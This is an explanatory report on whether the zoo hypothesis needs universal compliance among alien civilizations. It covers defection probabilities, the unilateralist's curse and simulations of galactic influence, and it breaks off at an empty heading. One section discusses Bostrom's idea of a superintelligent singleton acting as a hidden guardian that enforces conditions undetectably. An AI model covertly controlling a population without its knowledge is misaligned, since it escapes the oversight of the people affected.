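# Does a hidden quarantine need everyone's compliance, and would a single superintelligent guardian escape that need?

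## What the zoo hypothesis says and what a singleton is

The zoo hypothesis proposes that extraterrestrial civilizations know of Earth and deliberately avoid contact with it. Astronomers use it to explain why we have found no sign of other civilizations. A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The concept comes from philosophical work on humanity's long-term future. The two ideas are largely unrelated except on the question of how a no-contact rule could hold among many independent civilizations for millions of years.

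### The Fermi paradox

The zoo hypothesis is one answer to the Fermi paradox. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the Apparent Absence of Extraterrestrial Technological Civilizations Down to the Zoo Hypothesis or Nothing?*, describe the paradox as a mismatch between many people's expectation that the universe holds plenty of advanced technological life and the absence of any sign of it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, where everybody was. Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, gathered the recollections of the three other men at the table. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi estimating the odds of Earth-like planets, life and high technology and concluding that visitors ought to have come long ago. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the paradox itself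 to Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that an advanced civilization could travel between the stars and fill the Galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age. Since nobody has settled the Solar System, Hart concluded that no such civilization exists. According to Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, the Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, so civilizations that arose on Earth's schedule should typically have a head start of about 2.5 billion years on us.

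We may be wrong to expect other civilizations at all. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the usual estimates treat very uncertain quantities as if they were known. When the uncertainty is represented realistically, there is a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe, so seeing no sign of others should not be surprising. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch argue that technological civilizations either are extremely rare in the Galaxy or exist and are hiding. Crawford leans towards rarity. The zoo hypothesis is therefore needed only if civilizations are common, and every argument about how a zoo would operate depends on that condition.

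### Ball's proposal

The radio astronomer John A. Ball proposed the idea in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), a short paper in *Icarus*. He suggested that extraterrestrial intelligence might be almost everywhere, and might not interact with humanity because it has set Earth aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. Ball meant this as the opposite of a popular view at the time, that extraterrestrials were trying to make contact. He also thought deliberate avoidance was the only way to understand the silence, but he later softened that claim. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985), he listed ten possible answers to Fermi's question, two of which were versions of the zoo hypothesis. He called indifference (they know about humanity and do not care) a likely answer that people dislike because it hurts their pride.

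In passages quoted in *The Laboratory Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022), Ball assumed that few civilizations should be near humanity's stage of development, since that stage is so brief. The rest would be either primitive or perhaps a few million years ahead. He observed that on Earth, more advanced societies have mostly destroyed, tamed or absorbed the ones that fell behind. He concluded that only the most advanced civilizations need consideration, being "in some sense, in control of the universe." This reduces the number of parties that have to cooperate in running a zoo, but not to one. The analogy also comes from conquest on a single planet, where the conquerors could reach everybody.

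Ball was more tentative about motives. In the 1973 paper he pointed to human practice, since people set up nature reserves and leave some uncontacted tribes alone. By 1985 he had a possible motive for avoiding contact, taken from a 1977 article by Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris, who argued that full contact with a superior civilization would cut short humanity's own development. Advanced civilizations would already know nearly everything, and humans would only have to learn it. Ball said he would rather do research than be a pupil forever. No one knows whether a civilization millions of years old would share that preference. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, notes that critics of such proposals usually begin by objecting that they project human motives onto aliens.

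Ball (2004) revised his list in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* and gave two explanations for why humans don't know of their neighbours. The neighbours may be hiding, or they may not care whether they are noticed and humans may not yet be clever enough to notice them. Only hiding makes a zoo in the sense that matters here, because neighbours who don't care about being noticed have no rule for anyone to break.

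Ball predicted that humanity will never find the hidden civilizations, because they do not want to be found and have the technology to prevent it. Without the technology they would eventually give themselves away, and without the wish to hide they would have no reason to use it. Ball admitted that this prediction puts his hypothesis in an awkward position. The discovery of an alien civilization would refute it, but no observation could confirm it, because continued silence fits a successful zoo and an empty Galaxy equally well. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII* quotes him calling his own idea pessimistic and psychologically unpleasant, but adding that unpleasant hypotheses have often turned out to be correct. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch are more hopeful about evidence. They think that continued exploration might let humanity tell a zoo from an empty Galaxy within the next half-century,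 because a zoo would have so much to hide.

### Leaving alone and staying hidden

In Ball's "perfect zoo", the animals do not interact with their keepers and do not know that they have any. This description contains two separate conditions. Non-interference means that the keepers do not alter the development of the population they guard. Concealment means that the population stays unaware of the keepers. In this report, "quarantine" means that both conditions hold.

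The astronomer Frank Drake listed a non-intervention ethic and the zoo hypothesis as separate answers to Fermi's question. The ethic forbids civilizations to intervene in each other's lives, so colonists who found Earth inhabited would move on. Drake saw no case for it, since human history offers no support. In the zoo hypothesis, the keepers watch us in secret. Colonists who obeyed the ethic could leave a beacon in orbit around the next star, but zookeepers could not, because it would reveal them.

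Concealment can fail while non-interference holds. Crawford describes how dust might cause this. Any civilization that works in space produces debris, and the light of its star will push the smallest fragments, specks of unusual alloy about a micron across, into interstellar space. Some will drift into the Solar System, and Crawford doubts that even a very old quarantine around Earth could keep them out. If a geologist found one in lunar soil, humanity would know that another civilization had existed, even though nobody had visited Earth or changed anything on it.

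One entry in Ball's 1985 list describes the reverse failure, with other civilizations studying humanity and "occasionally even dabbling" in its affairs. For example, a keeper who secretly steered an asteroid away from Earth would change the history of life without anyone on Earth knowing why. Ball placed this possibility outside science because secret meddling would make every human experiment and observation suspect.

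Keepers can interfere without ever being detected, but a population that learns about them will probably not carry on as before, so a failure of concealment tends to become a failure of non-interference too. How much interference results depends on what the population finds. A grain of odd metal would start arguments among scientists, whereas a library of alien physics would bring about what Kuiper and Morris feared.

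### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he applies it to a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". He says this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

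A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, so the definition does not require a machine. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, would qualify only if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents could decide what the singleton does. Singletons could be good, bad or neutral. According to Bostrom, they could all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble to colonize space that wastes resources everybody could have used. He does not discuss zoos, but a rule of no contact poses the same kind of problem, since it works only if independent parties all hold back.

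A singleton could also form without anyone taking over. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense, and therefore as a singleton. He describes a related route, a moral code that enforces itself. Its followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders, and once enough agents have joined and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts are better off joining. A galactic ban on contacting young civilizations could conceivably spread this way. But agreement alone may not give anyone the power to put down an internal threat, and a singleton made of shared values would last only as long as its members kept sharing them.

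Whether a power is a singleton also depends on who else is within reach. One universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. A power that ruled nearly the whole Galaxy, but not the one neighbour able to send a ship to Earth, would not be a singleton in the sense that matters for a quarantine.

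Bostrom's note describes a possible singleton very similar to Ball's zookeeper. He writes that a superintelligent singleton might operate so that its presence was "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants." It could subtly enforce certain background conditions, for instance to guarantee security, and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone. A guardian is a singleton that protects a population while hiding from it. The singleton Bostrom describes would be a guardian if it controlled a region of space that included a young civilization and aimed to protect that civilization unseen. Several writers have since proposed an AI for this kind of role.

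Bostrom's singleton fits the zoo hypothesis less closely than it first appears to. Bostrom was thinking mainly about the future of life that began on Earth, and he offered the undetectable enforcer as a possibility without saying how it would stay hidden. Hiding from people going about their daily business is also much easier than hiding from people who search for a guardian with telescopes and in lunar soil. And a guardian that enforces background conditions in the world people live in is already interfering with them, however gently. To meet Ball's standard as well, it would have to confine its enforcement to outsiders and its own parts.

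### Three readings of "everyone must comply"

Critics of the zoo hypothesis often say that it needs universal compliance, because a single message or spacecraft could break the ban (*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, 2016). "Universal compliance" can mean at least three things, and a guardian would help with some more than others.

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, says the hypothesis's most basic assumption is that extraterrestrial civilizations share a "uniformity of motive" in shielding Earth from contact. On this reading, the hypothesis claims that all of them want to comply, and Bostrom's convergence of values is the kind of process that could make that true.

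The zoo hypothesis requires every civilization that could contact humanity to keep quiet, but they need not all have the same motive. One might want to talk to us and stay silent out of fear, or because someone stronger prevents it. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), Crawford and Schulze-Makuch say that the civilizations would have to agree on the same rules and also adhere to them, possibly for billions of years. Over that much time, far more civilizations would have to comply than exist at any one moment. Crawford works through an optimistic case in which one new civilization arises in the Galaxy every year and each lasts a thousand years. Only about a thousand would exist today, but some ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, and every one of them able to reach Earth would have had to follow the rules.

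A quarantine may instead need something to contain every breach. A breach is any event by which interference, or evidence of the keepers, reaches the guarded population. Containing it means stopping or undoing it before the population learns from it or changes because of it. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) observes that a zoo assumes efficient control over both trespassers and accidental disclosures. A trespasser is a defector, an agent that could keep the rule but deliberately breaks it. An accidental disclosure is a leak that nobody decided on, such as waste heat or Crawford's drifting specks. Universal compliance would therefore not be enough, because civilizations that all complied could still leak. Nor would one defector's message necessarily end the quarantine, since something could intercept it on the way.

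## Why one civilization that breaks the rule might be enough

The main objection to the zoo hypothesis, almost as old as the hypothesis itself, is that the more civilizations there are and the longer they have to stay hidden, the more likely it is that one of them will break the rule. How fast that likelihood rises depends on whether they decide independently.

### Hart's argument

Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. Some people explained this by saying that space travel is infeasible or that nobody has had time to get here. Hart was more interested in explanations he called sociological, in which extraterrestrials could have come but chose not to. He explicitly included Ball's zoo hypothesis in this group, along with the ideas that advanced civilizations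 prefer spiritual contemplation or blow themselves up.

Hart objected that each of these motives might explain why one civilization stayed away, but not why every civilization always did. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega cared only for contemplation in 600,000 BC. That would explain why they stayed at home then, but cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 or 598,000 BC might have been keener on travel. Even if the Vegans never changed, their temperament would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A sociological explanation works only if it applies "to every race in the Galaxy, and at every time". Hart added that a motive effective half the time, or even 90% of the time, would not be enough, because Earth stays unsettled only if every civilization with the chance to settle it declines.

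He also pointed out that no accepted theory predicts such restraint. The only evidence of how technological societies behave comes from humans, who have explored and settled every part of the globe they could.

To stay hidden, zookeepers have to prevent more kinds of event than Hart was discussing with Fact A. A radio message that arrived tomorrow would end concealment even if nobody had settled anywhere. An old visit that left no trace would do the keepers little harm, though. Hart allowed that visitors might have come and gone, so long as none stayed, so a tourist who landed briefly in 600,000 BC would have broken the keepers' rule without contradicting Fact A or revealing the keepers to anyone alive today.

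The argument could undermine many explanations of the Fermi paradox besides the zoo hypothesis. According to *Social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, more than half of the several dozen known explanations depend on assumptions about how extraterrestrial civilizations behave.

### The monocultural fallacy

The novelist Olaf Stapledon noticed the difficulty decades before Hart. His *Star Maker* (1937) surveys the history of intelligent life across the Galaxy, and Crawford and Schulze-Makuch quote its remark that "different kinds of races were apt to have different policies for the galaxy", in a passage reprinted by Centauri Dreams. Elsewhere in the novel, the worlds have given up war but still quarrel over whether to build utopias, contact other galaxies or focus mainly on spiritual matters. They could live in peace despite these disagreements, but running a zoo would have required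 them to agree on a policy.

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) called this mistake the "monocultural fallacy". The fallacy is to take an explanation that could plausibly fit one culture of one species and apply it, without exception, to every culture of every species in the Galaxy's history. They also considered the reply that only a handful of spacefaring species ever arose, so the explanation has to hold only a handful of times. But this amounts to saying that intelligent life is rare, which is roughly what Hart concluded.

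That reply is a problem for anyone who argues for a crowded Galaxy, but it does not rule out a nearly empty one in which the only other civilization happens to keep Earth as a reserve. People who frame the choice as "the zoo hypothesis or nothing" tend to overlook this possibility, that civilizations are both rare and hiding. But Ball proposed the zoo for a Galaxy full of life, where the objection applies in full.

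Crawford and Schulze-Makuch set out that choice together but disagree about which option is likelier. *After all of this time searching for aliens, are we stuck with the zoo hypothesis?* (2024) reports that Schulze-Makuch, unlike Crawford, favours the zoo hypothesis. Schulze-Makuch cannot believe that humanity is so unusual. He is also impressed by reports of unidentified aerial phenomena, though he concedes they are too speculative to support a scientific argument. He has bet Crawford a bottle of whiskey that some proof of extraterrestrials will turn up within 15 years.

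Crawford has since gone further, writing in his 2026 paper that the zoo hypothesis "appears incompatible" with civilizations being common, because there seems no reason to assume that many of them would all abide by the same rules. If he is right, the hypothesis can't reconcile a crowded Galaxy with the silence, which is the only reason astronomers wanted it. But the lack of a reason to expect a common rule doesn't show that one is impossible, and Crawford doesn't estimate how improbable it would be.

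A local agreement would not be enough either, because stars circle the centre of the Galaxy at different rates and Earth's neighbours change over time. David Brin pointed this out in 1983, and Centauri Dreams concludes that cultural uniformity would have to extend across nearly the whole Galaxy.

Webb writes in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?* that a single "immature civilization" poking its fingers through the bars of the cage would be enough to end the embargo. He also asks why humans see no engineering projects or communications elsewhere in the Galaxy. A civilization would sacrifice little by staying away from one planet, but a lot by stopping all visible activity for the sake of its inhabitants. It might therefore be very reliable about not interfering but much less reliable about staying hidden.

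### How the odds fall

Suppose that *N* civilizations can reach Earth, and that each has the same probability *p* of defecting at some point during the quarantine, whatever the others do. One civilization keeps the rule with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that all of them keep it is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p*, each civilization's chance of defecting, is 1%, the quarantine has a 90% chance of holding with ten civilizations, a 37% chance with a hundred, and less than a one in 20,000 chance with a thousand. Hart's motive that works 90% of the time gives a *p* of 10%, and the chance that a hundred civilizations would all hold back is then about one in 38,000. If all ten billion civilizations in Crawford's optimistic case had been able to reach Earth, *p* could be no more than about one in 14 billion for the quarantine to have an even chance of holding.

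Civilizations would not all be equally reliable, which makes the quarantine more likely to fail. If ninety-nine of them never defect and the hundredth has a 50% chance of defecting, the quarantine has a 50% chance of holding. If the same total risk were spread evenly, so that each civilization had a 0.5% chance of defecting, the quarantine's chance of holding would rise to 61%.

Hart's Vegans, who might change their minds in any millennium, call for a version that includes time. Let each civilization defect at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The probability that all *N* of them hold back for *T* years is

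exp(−*NrT*)

The product *NrT* is the expected number of defections over the whole period. If that number is one, the quarantine has a 37% chance of surviving. For an even chance, it has to be about 0.69. If ten civilizations are to have an even chance of maintaining the quarantine for a million years, each can therefore defect, on average, only about once in 14 million years. For a billion years, which is closer to what Crawford and Schulze-Makuch have in mind, each can defect only about once in 14 billion years, which is slightly longer than the universe has existed.

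Assuming a constant rate of violations may be too pessimistic. Rules sometimes become harder to break as they age. If the rate halved every thousand years, most of a civilization's lifetime risk would fall in its first few thousand years, and extending the quarantine after that would add little risk from that civilization. But new civilizations would still arise, each with its own risky early period, so the total risk would depend more on the number of newcomers than on the number of years.

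The value of *N* is also easy to underestimate. *SETI in 2022* (Clement et al., 2024), a review of that year's research, describes Lindsey's work on the assumption that a civilization is a "unified rational actor". Political scientists have criticized that assumption for human states, and Lindsey argues that it is probably no better founded for extraterrestrials. If a faction, a company or an individual with a transmitter could reach Earth without their government's permission, *N* should count those parties too.

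### When decisions are linked

Both formulas assume that the civilizations decide independently. If they all follow one shared decision instead, the quarantine survives with probability 1 − *p*, whatever the value of *N*. With a *p* of 1%, the chance that a hundred civilizations all keep the rule rises from 37% to 99%. If the hundred formed ten independent blocs, each deciding as a unit, the chance would be 90%. The objection therefore loses much of its strength if the civilizations have something in common that links their decisions.

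Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect. Nobody knows whether advanced civilizations are prone to defect, and the answer might be the same for all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that something reliably holds every civilization back, and that otherwise each defects independently with a probability of 2%. The average risk per civilization is still 1%, but the probability that a hundred civilizations all hold back is now 57%. For a thousand it is still 50%, because it cannot fall below the chance that the common restraint exists. A zoo in a crowded Galaxy therefore needs a common cause for everyone's restraint, but the number of civilizations doesn't determine how likely such a cause is, so it cannot refute the zoo by itself.

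A law of physics would be the best candidate. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology reaches a plateau not far above the human level, so nobody can build the vast structures that astronomers look for. If nature sets the limit, it applies to all civilizations, however different their biology and societies. His explanation thus avoids Hart's objection where engineering is the limit, but self-replicating probes might still be possible at the plateau. Corbet says that perhaps the weakest link in his argument is that it needs either enough civilizations to halt exploration or all of them to forgo such probes. He proposes that they would fear what the probes might become and grow bored with what the probes found. These are motives rather than physical limits, so the explanation again requires every civilization to share them.

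Physics constrains the keepers of a zoo less than it constrains the civilizations in Corbet's Galaxy, so whatever links the keepers' decisions has to act on what they want, believe or fear.

### Weakest links and well-meaning defectors

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a type of public good with the same structure, which he called a weakest-link good. In his example, each landowner on an imaginary island builds the stretch of sea wall on his own plot. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected, and extra height elsewhere is wasted. Similarly, the silence of ninety-nine civilizations is wasted if the hundredth broadcasts.

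His analysis is partly encouraging for a zoo. People often fail to provide public goods because each hopes that the others will do it. On the island, nobody else's wall can make up for a gap in one's own, so landowners with similar interests have good reason to build. Likewise, a civilization that values the quarantine cannot leave keeping quiet to its neighbours. But it also has to trust all of them, because one civilization that doesn't value the quarantine can end it, just as one landowner who doesn't mind a flood can let the water in for everyone. If a civilization expects someone else to break the silence anyway, its own restraint achieves nothing, and it may prefer to speak first.

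A defector need not be indifferent or selfish, however. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed how a group that cares only about the common good can still produce one. Their paper is not about extraterrestrials, but the model carries over directly. Suppose that contact would harm humanity and that every civilization wants to avoid harm. None of them knows the true value of contact. Each makes its own estimate, which is the true value plus a random error, and makes contact if the estimate comes out positive. If *p* is the probability that one civilization mistakes the harm for a benefit, the probability that at least one does so is

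1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The chance that the quarantine fails follows the same formula as before. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the errors in the agents' estimates follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the size of the harm. A single agent then mistakes the harm for a benefit about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to lie further above the truth as the number of estimates grows. For a hundred civilizations to have a 50% chance of all holding back, the harm would have to be about two and a half times the standard deviation of the errors.

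The paper's real-world cases include the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Another case is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept the secret. The staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A risk estimate that counted only the four governments would have set *N*, the number of actors able to reveal the secret, too low.

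Bostrom and colleagues suggest ways to lift the curse. The agents could share their evidence and decide together, but a question and its answer may take thousands of years to cross the Galaxy. Without communicating, an agent about to act could consider what it would mean to be the only one who thought this a good idea, and demand stronger evidence. In the paper's example, where the agents think good and bad initiatives equally likely beforehand, each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the initiative's value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. A careful civilization could reason this way about Earth and treat its neighbours' long silence as a warning. But it would need some idea of how many others there are, and the correction would not restrain a civilization that wanted contact for its own purposes.

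*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the argument, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. Lone actors have sometimes been right. If contact would benefit humanity, the civilization that broke the quarantine would deserve thanks. The quarantine would still end, and sooner, because more civilizations would correctly judge contact to be worthwhile.

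### Would the survivors think alike?

Defenders of the zoo hypothesis can answer that the civilizations able to reach Earth are not a random sample. A species with enough energy for interstellar travel could also destroy itself, so perhaps only restrained and cooperative societies last long enough to get here. Their shared history of survival would then link their decisions.

How much this helps depends on how thorough the selection is. Suppose half of all young civilizations are reckless and half are restrained, and that all the restrained ones survive but 99% of the reckless ones destroy themselves. About 1% of the survivors are still reckless. If there are a hundred survivors, the probability that none of them is reckless is about 37%, the same as before. Selection this harsh would be remarkable, yet a quarantine would still be more likely to fail than to hold. Hart similarly argued that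 one or two civilizations may have blown themselves up, but that it is implausible that every one of 10,000 has.

Selection might also favour the wrong trait. Avoiding nuclear war requires restraint towards equals who can hit back, and humans have often shown such restraint while treating weaker societies badly. Haqq-Misra and Baum's related "sustainability solution" holds that fast-growing civilizations burn out and only slow-growing ones last. This would help explain why nobody has filled the Galaxy, but not why a slow-growing civilization would avoid sending a message. Wright and colleagues argue that many arguments of this type commit the monocultural fallacy, and note that living things tend to multiply until something limits them. If even a few surviving civilizations are expansive, they are the ones most likely to turn up near Earth.

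A stronger version of the reply relies on reason instead of selection. If there is a correct way to treat young civilizations, sufficiently advanced minds might all discover it. Their decisions would then be linked in the way that removes *N* from the formula. But the quarantine would need that shared answer to be that contact is wrong, and a civilization that watched humans die of curable diseases might conclude the opposite. Even complete agreement on values would not remove the unilateralist's curse, because Bostrom and colleagues assume agents who all want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. Surviving civilizations would also have to agree on the facts, including how a particular species would react to contact.

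### If the quarantine only has to be short

Another reply shortens the period in which other civilizations would have had reason to send probes to Earth. Wandel (2022), in *The Fermi Paradox revisited*, proposed that civilizations don't explore every planet with life because there are too many, just as humanity would not send a major mission to every asteroid. They might save their probes for planets with signs of technology, such as radio broadcasts. Earth's broadcasts began less than a century ago, so a reply at the speed of light could have reached us only from within about 50 light-years, and a probe travelling at a fifth of that speed only from within about 16.

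Wandel calculates when a visit or message becomes likely, a time he calls the Contact Era. Messages should become likely 2,000 years after a planet's first broadcasts if the Galaxy holds 10,000 civilizations, or 400 years after if it holds a million. Probes take longer, and his formula gives about 11,000 years for 10,000 civilizations and probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light.

He does not discuss the zoo hypothesis, and his civilizations are not hiding from anyone. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch connected the two ideas, which Centauri Dreams describes as one gambit to save the zoo hypothesis. If extraterrestrials care mainly about technological societies, they might need to enforce their policy for only a few thousand years, or even a few hundred.

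For ten civilizations to have an even chance of all staying quiet for a thousand years, they can each defect at most about once in 14,000 years on average, instead of once in 14 million. The table gives the average time between defections that each civilization would need for even odds.

| Civilizations able to reach Earth | Quarantine of 1,000 years | Quarantine of 1 million years | Quarantine of 1 billion years |
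|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,000 years | 14 million years | 14 billion years |
| 100 | 140,000 years | 140 million years | 140 billion years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 million years | 1.4 billion years | 1.4 trillion years |

The first entry requires each of the ten civilizations to have a 93% chance of getting through the thousand years without defecting, which a stable society could conceivably manage. A short period may also reduce *N*, because a civilization more than 500 light-years away that first learned of humanity from human radio signals could not get an answer back within a thousand years. With a hundred civilizations in range, though, most of the gain disappears.

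The shorter period applies only to concealment. Non-interference has had to hold for as long as there has been life on Earth to disturb, because a civilization could have settled the planet long before anyone was here to hide from. Wandel covers those billions of years by assuming that civilizations have no interest in planets without technology. As Clement et al. summarize his proposal, extraterrestrials "universally wait" for radio signals before coming. Hart's objection applies to "universally", since a single civilization interested in oceans or bacteria would be enough to break the rule. Webb makes a similar complaint about the zoo hypothesis itself, that respect for intelligent life might explain why ethical aliens spare humans but not why they spared a planet of single-celled organisms.

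A selection effect may explain part of that long record. People can ask why nobody took over the Earth only if nobody did, so they were bound to find an undisturbed history, however unusual such histories are. Wright and colleagues mention this argument, but in their version it favours an empty Galaxy, where a planet is left alone because nobody is there to disturb it. The selection effect also cannot explain concealment, since humans could exist and still receive a message.

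Distance makes even concealment difficult. A powerful broadcast that reaches Earth today from 20,000 light-years away left its source 20,000 years ago, when Earth had no radio and no sign that it soon would. Wandel himself notes that beacons sent in all directions do not depend on anyone having detected Earth's technology. A rule that required silence only towards technological societies would have allowed that broadcast. To keep humans ignorant, distant civilizations would have had to stop such broadcasts long before humans had detectable technology, either by choice or because an older civilization had already made the rule for them.

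## Whether the first civilization could bind all later ones

The number of civilizations would matter much less if one old civilization had set a rule that all the later ones inherited. That civilization would have to arise well before the others and influence newcomers tens of thousands of light-years away. Simulations suggest that a long head start is likely, but the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan argued in two papers that the first civilization's influence would probably not reach everyone.

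### From pre-emption to prohibition

The idea of a civilization with a presence everywhere owes a lot to Ronald Bracewell, a radio scientist at Stanford, who suggested in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960) that advanced societies might explore the Galaxy with probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), if such probes exist, we would expect one in the Solar System. However, much of the Solar System remains unsearched.

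In *Preemption of the Galaxy by the first advanced civilization* (1982), Bracewell observed that one species of travelling toolmakers spread into every habitable territory on Earth in far less time than a species takes to evolve. If the Galaxy works the same way, the first civilization to travel will have occupied it before a second one appears. Bracewell took this as a hint that humans are the first and may become the Galaxy's future population. He was not describing a zoo, since a civilization that spread as humans have would have settled Earth. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) models a modern version of pre-emption, in which expanding civilizations prevent advanced life from appearing anywhere in the volumes they control.

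Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987 is closer to Ball's proposal. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) summarizes it as a uniform policy among advanced civilizations of avoiding visible activity and contact with newcomers to the "Galactic Club". Their reasons might be ethical, prudential or practical. The policy covers newcomers in general, so nobody has to single out Earth. But Hart said there was no reason to expect a uniform policy, so the hypothesis has to explain how one would arise. Bracewell's head start offers an explanation, because the first civilization to get everywhere could make the rules for all the others.

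### The first civilization's time alone

Thomas Hair's *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (2011) estimated how long the first civilization would have had the Galaxy to itself. He started from the astronomer Charles Lineweaver's estimate that planets began forming about 9.3 billion years ago. If life followed Earth's timetable, it would have appeared some 600 million years later, and complex land animals 3.7 billion years after that. Intelligent life could therefore have existed for the past 5 billion years, as Centauri Dreams recounts.

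Hair's simulation used a bell curve to assign each civilization a random arrival date, when it could first receive interstellar messages. According to Forgan, who later repeated the work, Hair tried five settings and ran each 100 times. The settings had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilizations, an average arrival date of 13 billion years, and standard deviations between 650 million and 1.5 billion years. Forgan says Hair found that the first civilization might be alone for up to 300 million years. In Forgan's own 10,000 runs of one setting, the longest wait was about 2 billion years.

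The wait is long because the earliest civilizations arrive in the tail of the bell curve, where arrivals are sparse. With a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, the average gap between the first and second arrivals is about 540 million years for 100 civilizations and 380 million for 10,000, a reduction of only about 30%. Even with 10,000 civilizations and the narrowest spread, the average gap is about 160 million years.

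But the bell curve probably exaggerates the head start. If the dates count from the Big Bang, the first of 10,000 civilizations would on average arise about 1.5 billion years earlier than Lineweaver's figures allow. Excluding civilizations that arise too early cuts the average head start from 380 million years to a little over 20 million, which is still very long by human standards. *Statistics of Space Aliens* (Brakke 1998) used a different model and also concluded that the first civilization would probably have time to colonize the whole Galaxy before a second arose.

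In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Hair suggests that the first civilization's control could start an "unbroken chain of taboo" against greedy colonization, which later civilizations would pass on even if the founder had died out. The founder would only have to be the first to spread its doctrine over a large part of the Galaxy, not the first civilization to exist. Hair also asks whether the second civilization would even be allowed to evolve. If the first preferred to settle every planet, no others would evolve and there would be no zoo.

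A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that no culture could keep a taboo for 100 million years. If people had settled around 20 stars near the Sun, and each star had a new culture every century, some 20 million cultures would have had to respect it. If each decided independently, the quarantine would have even odds of lasting only if each culture's chance of breaking the taboo were at most about one in 29 million.

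### Measuring who can hear whom

Forgan raised a different difficulty. A civilization on the far side of the Galaxy might arise before the first one's signals reached it, and would then form its own views about contact. To find out how often this happens, Forgan defined a hegemony parameter, *H*. Hegemony here means one civilization's lasting influence over the conduct of all the others in a region. For two civilizations that arise one after the other,

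*H* = (*ct*)² − *d*²

where *t* is the time between their arrivals, *c* is the speed of light and *d* is the distance between them. The product *ct* is the distance light travels in that time. If it exceeds *d*, then *H* is positive, and the older civilization's signals can be waiting when the younger one builds its first radio telescope. If *H* is negative, the signals arrive too late.

Suppose two civilizations are 20 kiloparsecs (about 65,000 light-years) apart, which is most of the way across the Galaxy. If the older one has a head start of 10,000 years, its light has traveled only about 3 kiloparsecs when the younger one arises. *H* is then about −390 square kiloparsecs, and the first message arrives 55,000 years after the younger civilization arises. With a head start of a million years, light could have traveled about 307 kiloparsecs. *H* is then about 94,000 square kiloparsecs, and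 messages have been reaching the younger civilization's planet for 935,000 years before anyone there can detect them.

Without assuming that the first civilization survives, Forgan asked whether its influence could pass from each civilization to the next one to arise, in what he called a chain of culture. The chain breaks if any *H* is negative.

His simple model placed civilizations at random around a ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the Galaxy's centre, roughly where astronomers expect conditions to favour life. He ran it 10,000 times with each of Hair's five settings. In all five, *H* swung between positive and negative values and averaged close to zero, so the chain broke repeatedly.

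He also analysed 30 runs of a more realistic simulation, which builds a galaxy of stars with plausible ages, positions and compositions, gives some of them planets, and follows how life develops. The conditions for complex life were strict in these runs, so civilizations were few and some arose about 300 million years apart. Every run still had at least one broken link. In a more crowded version, where civilizations typically arose less than a million years apart, *H* was below zero almost throughout.

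### A mistake about the speed of light

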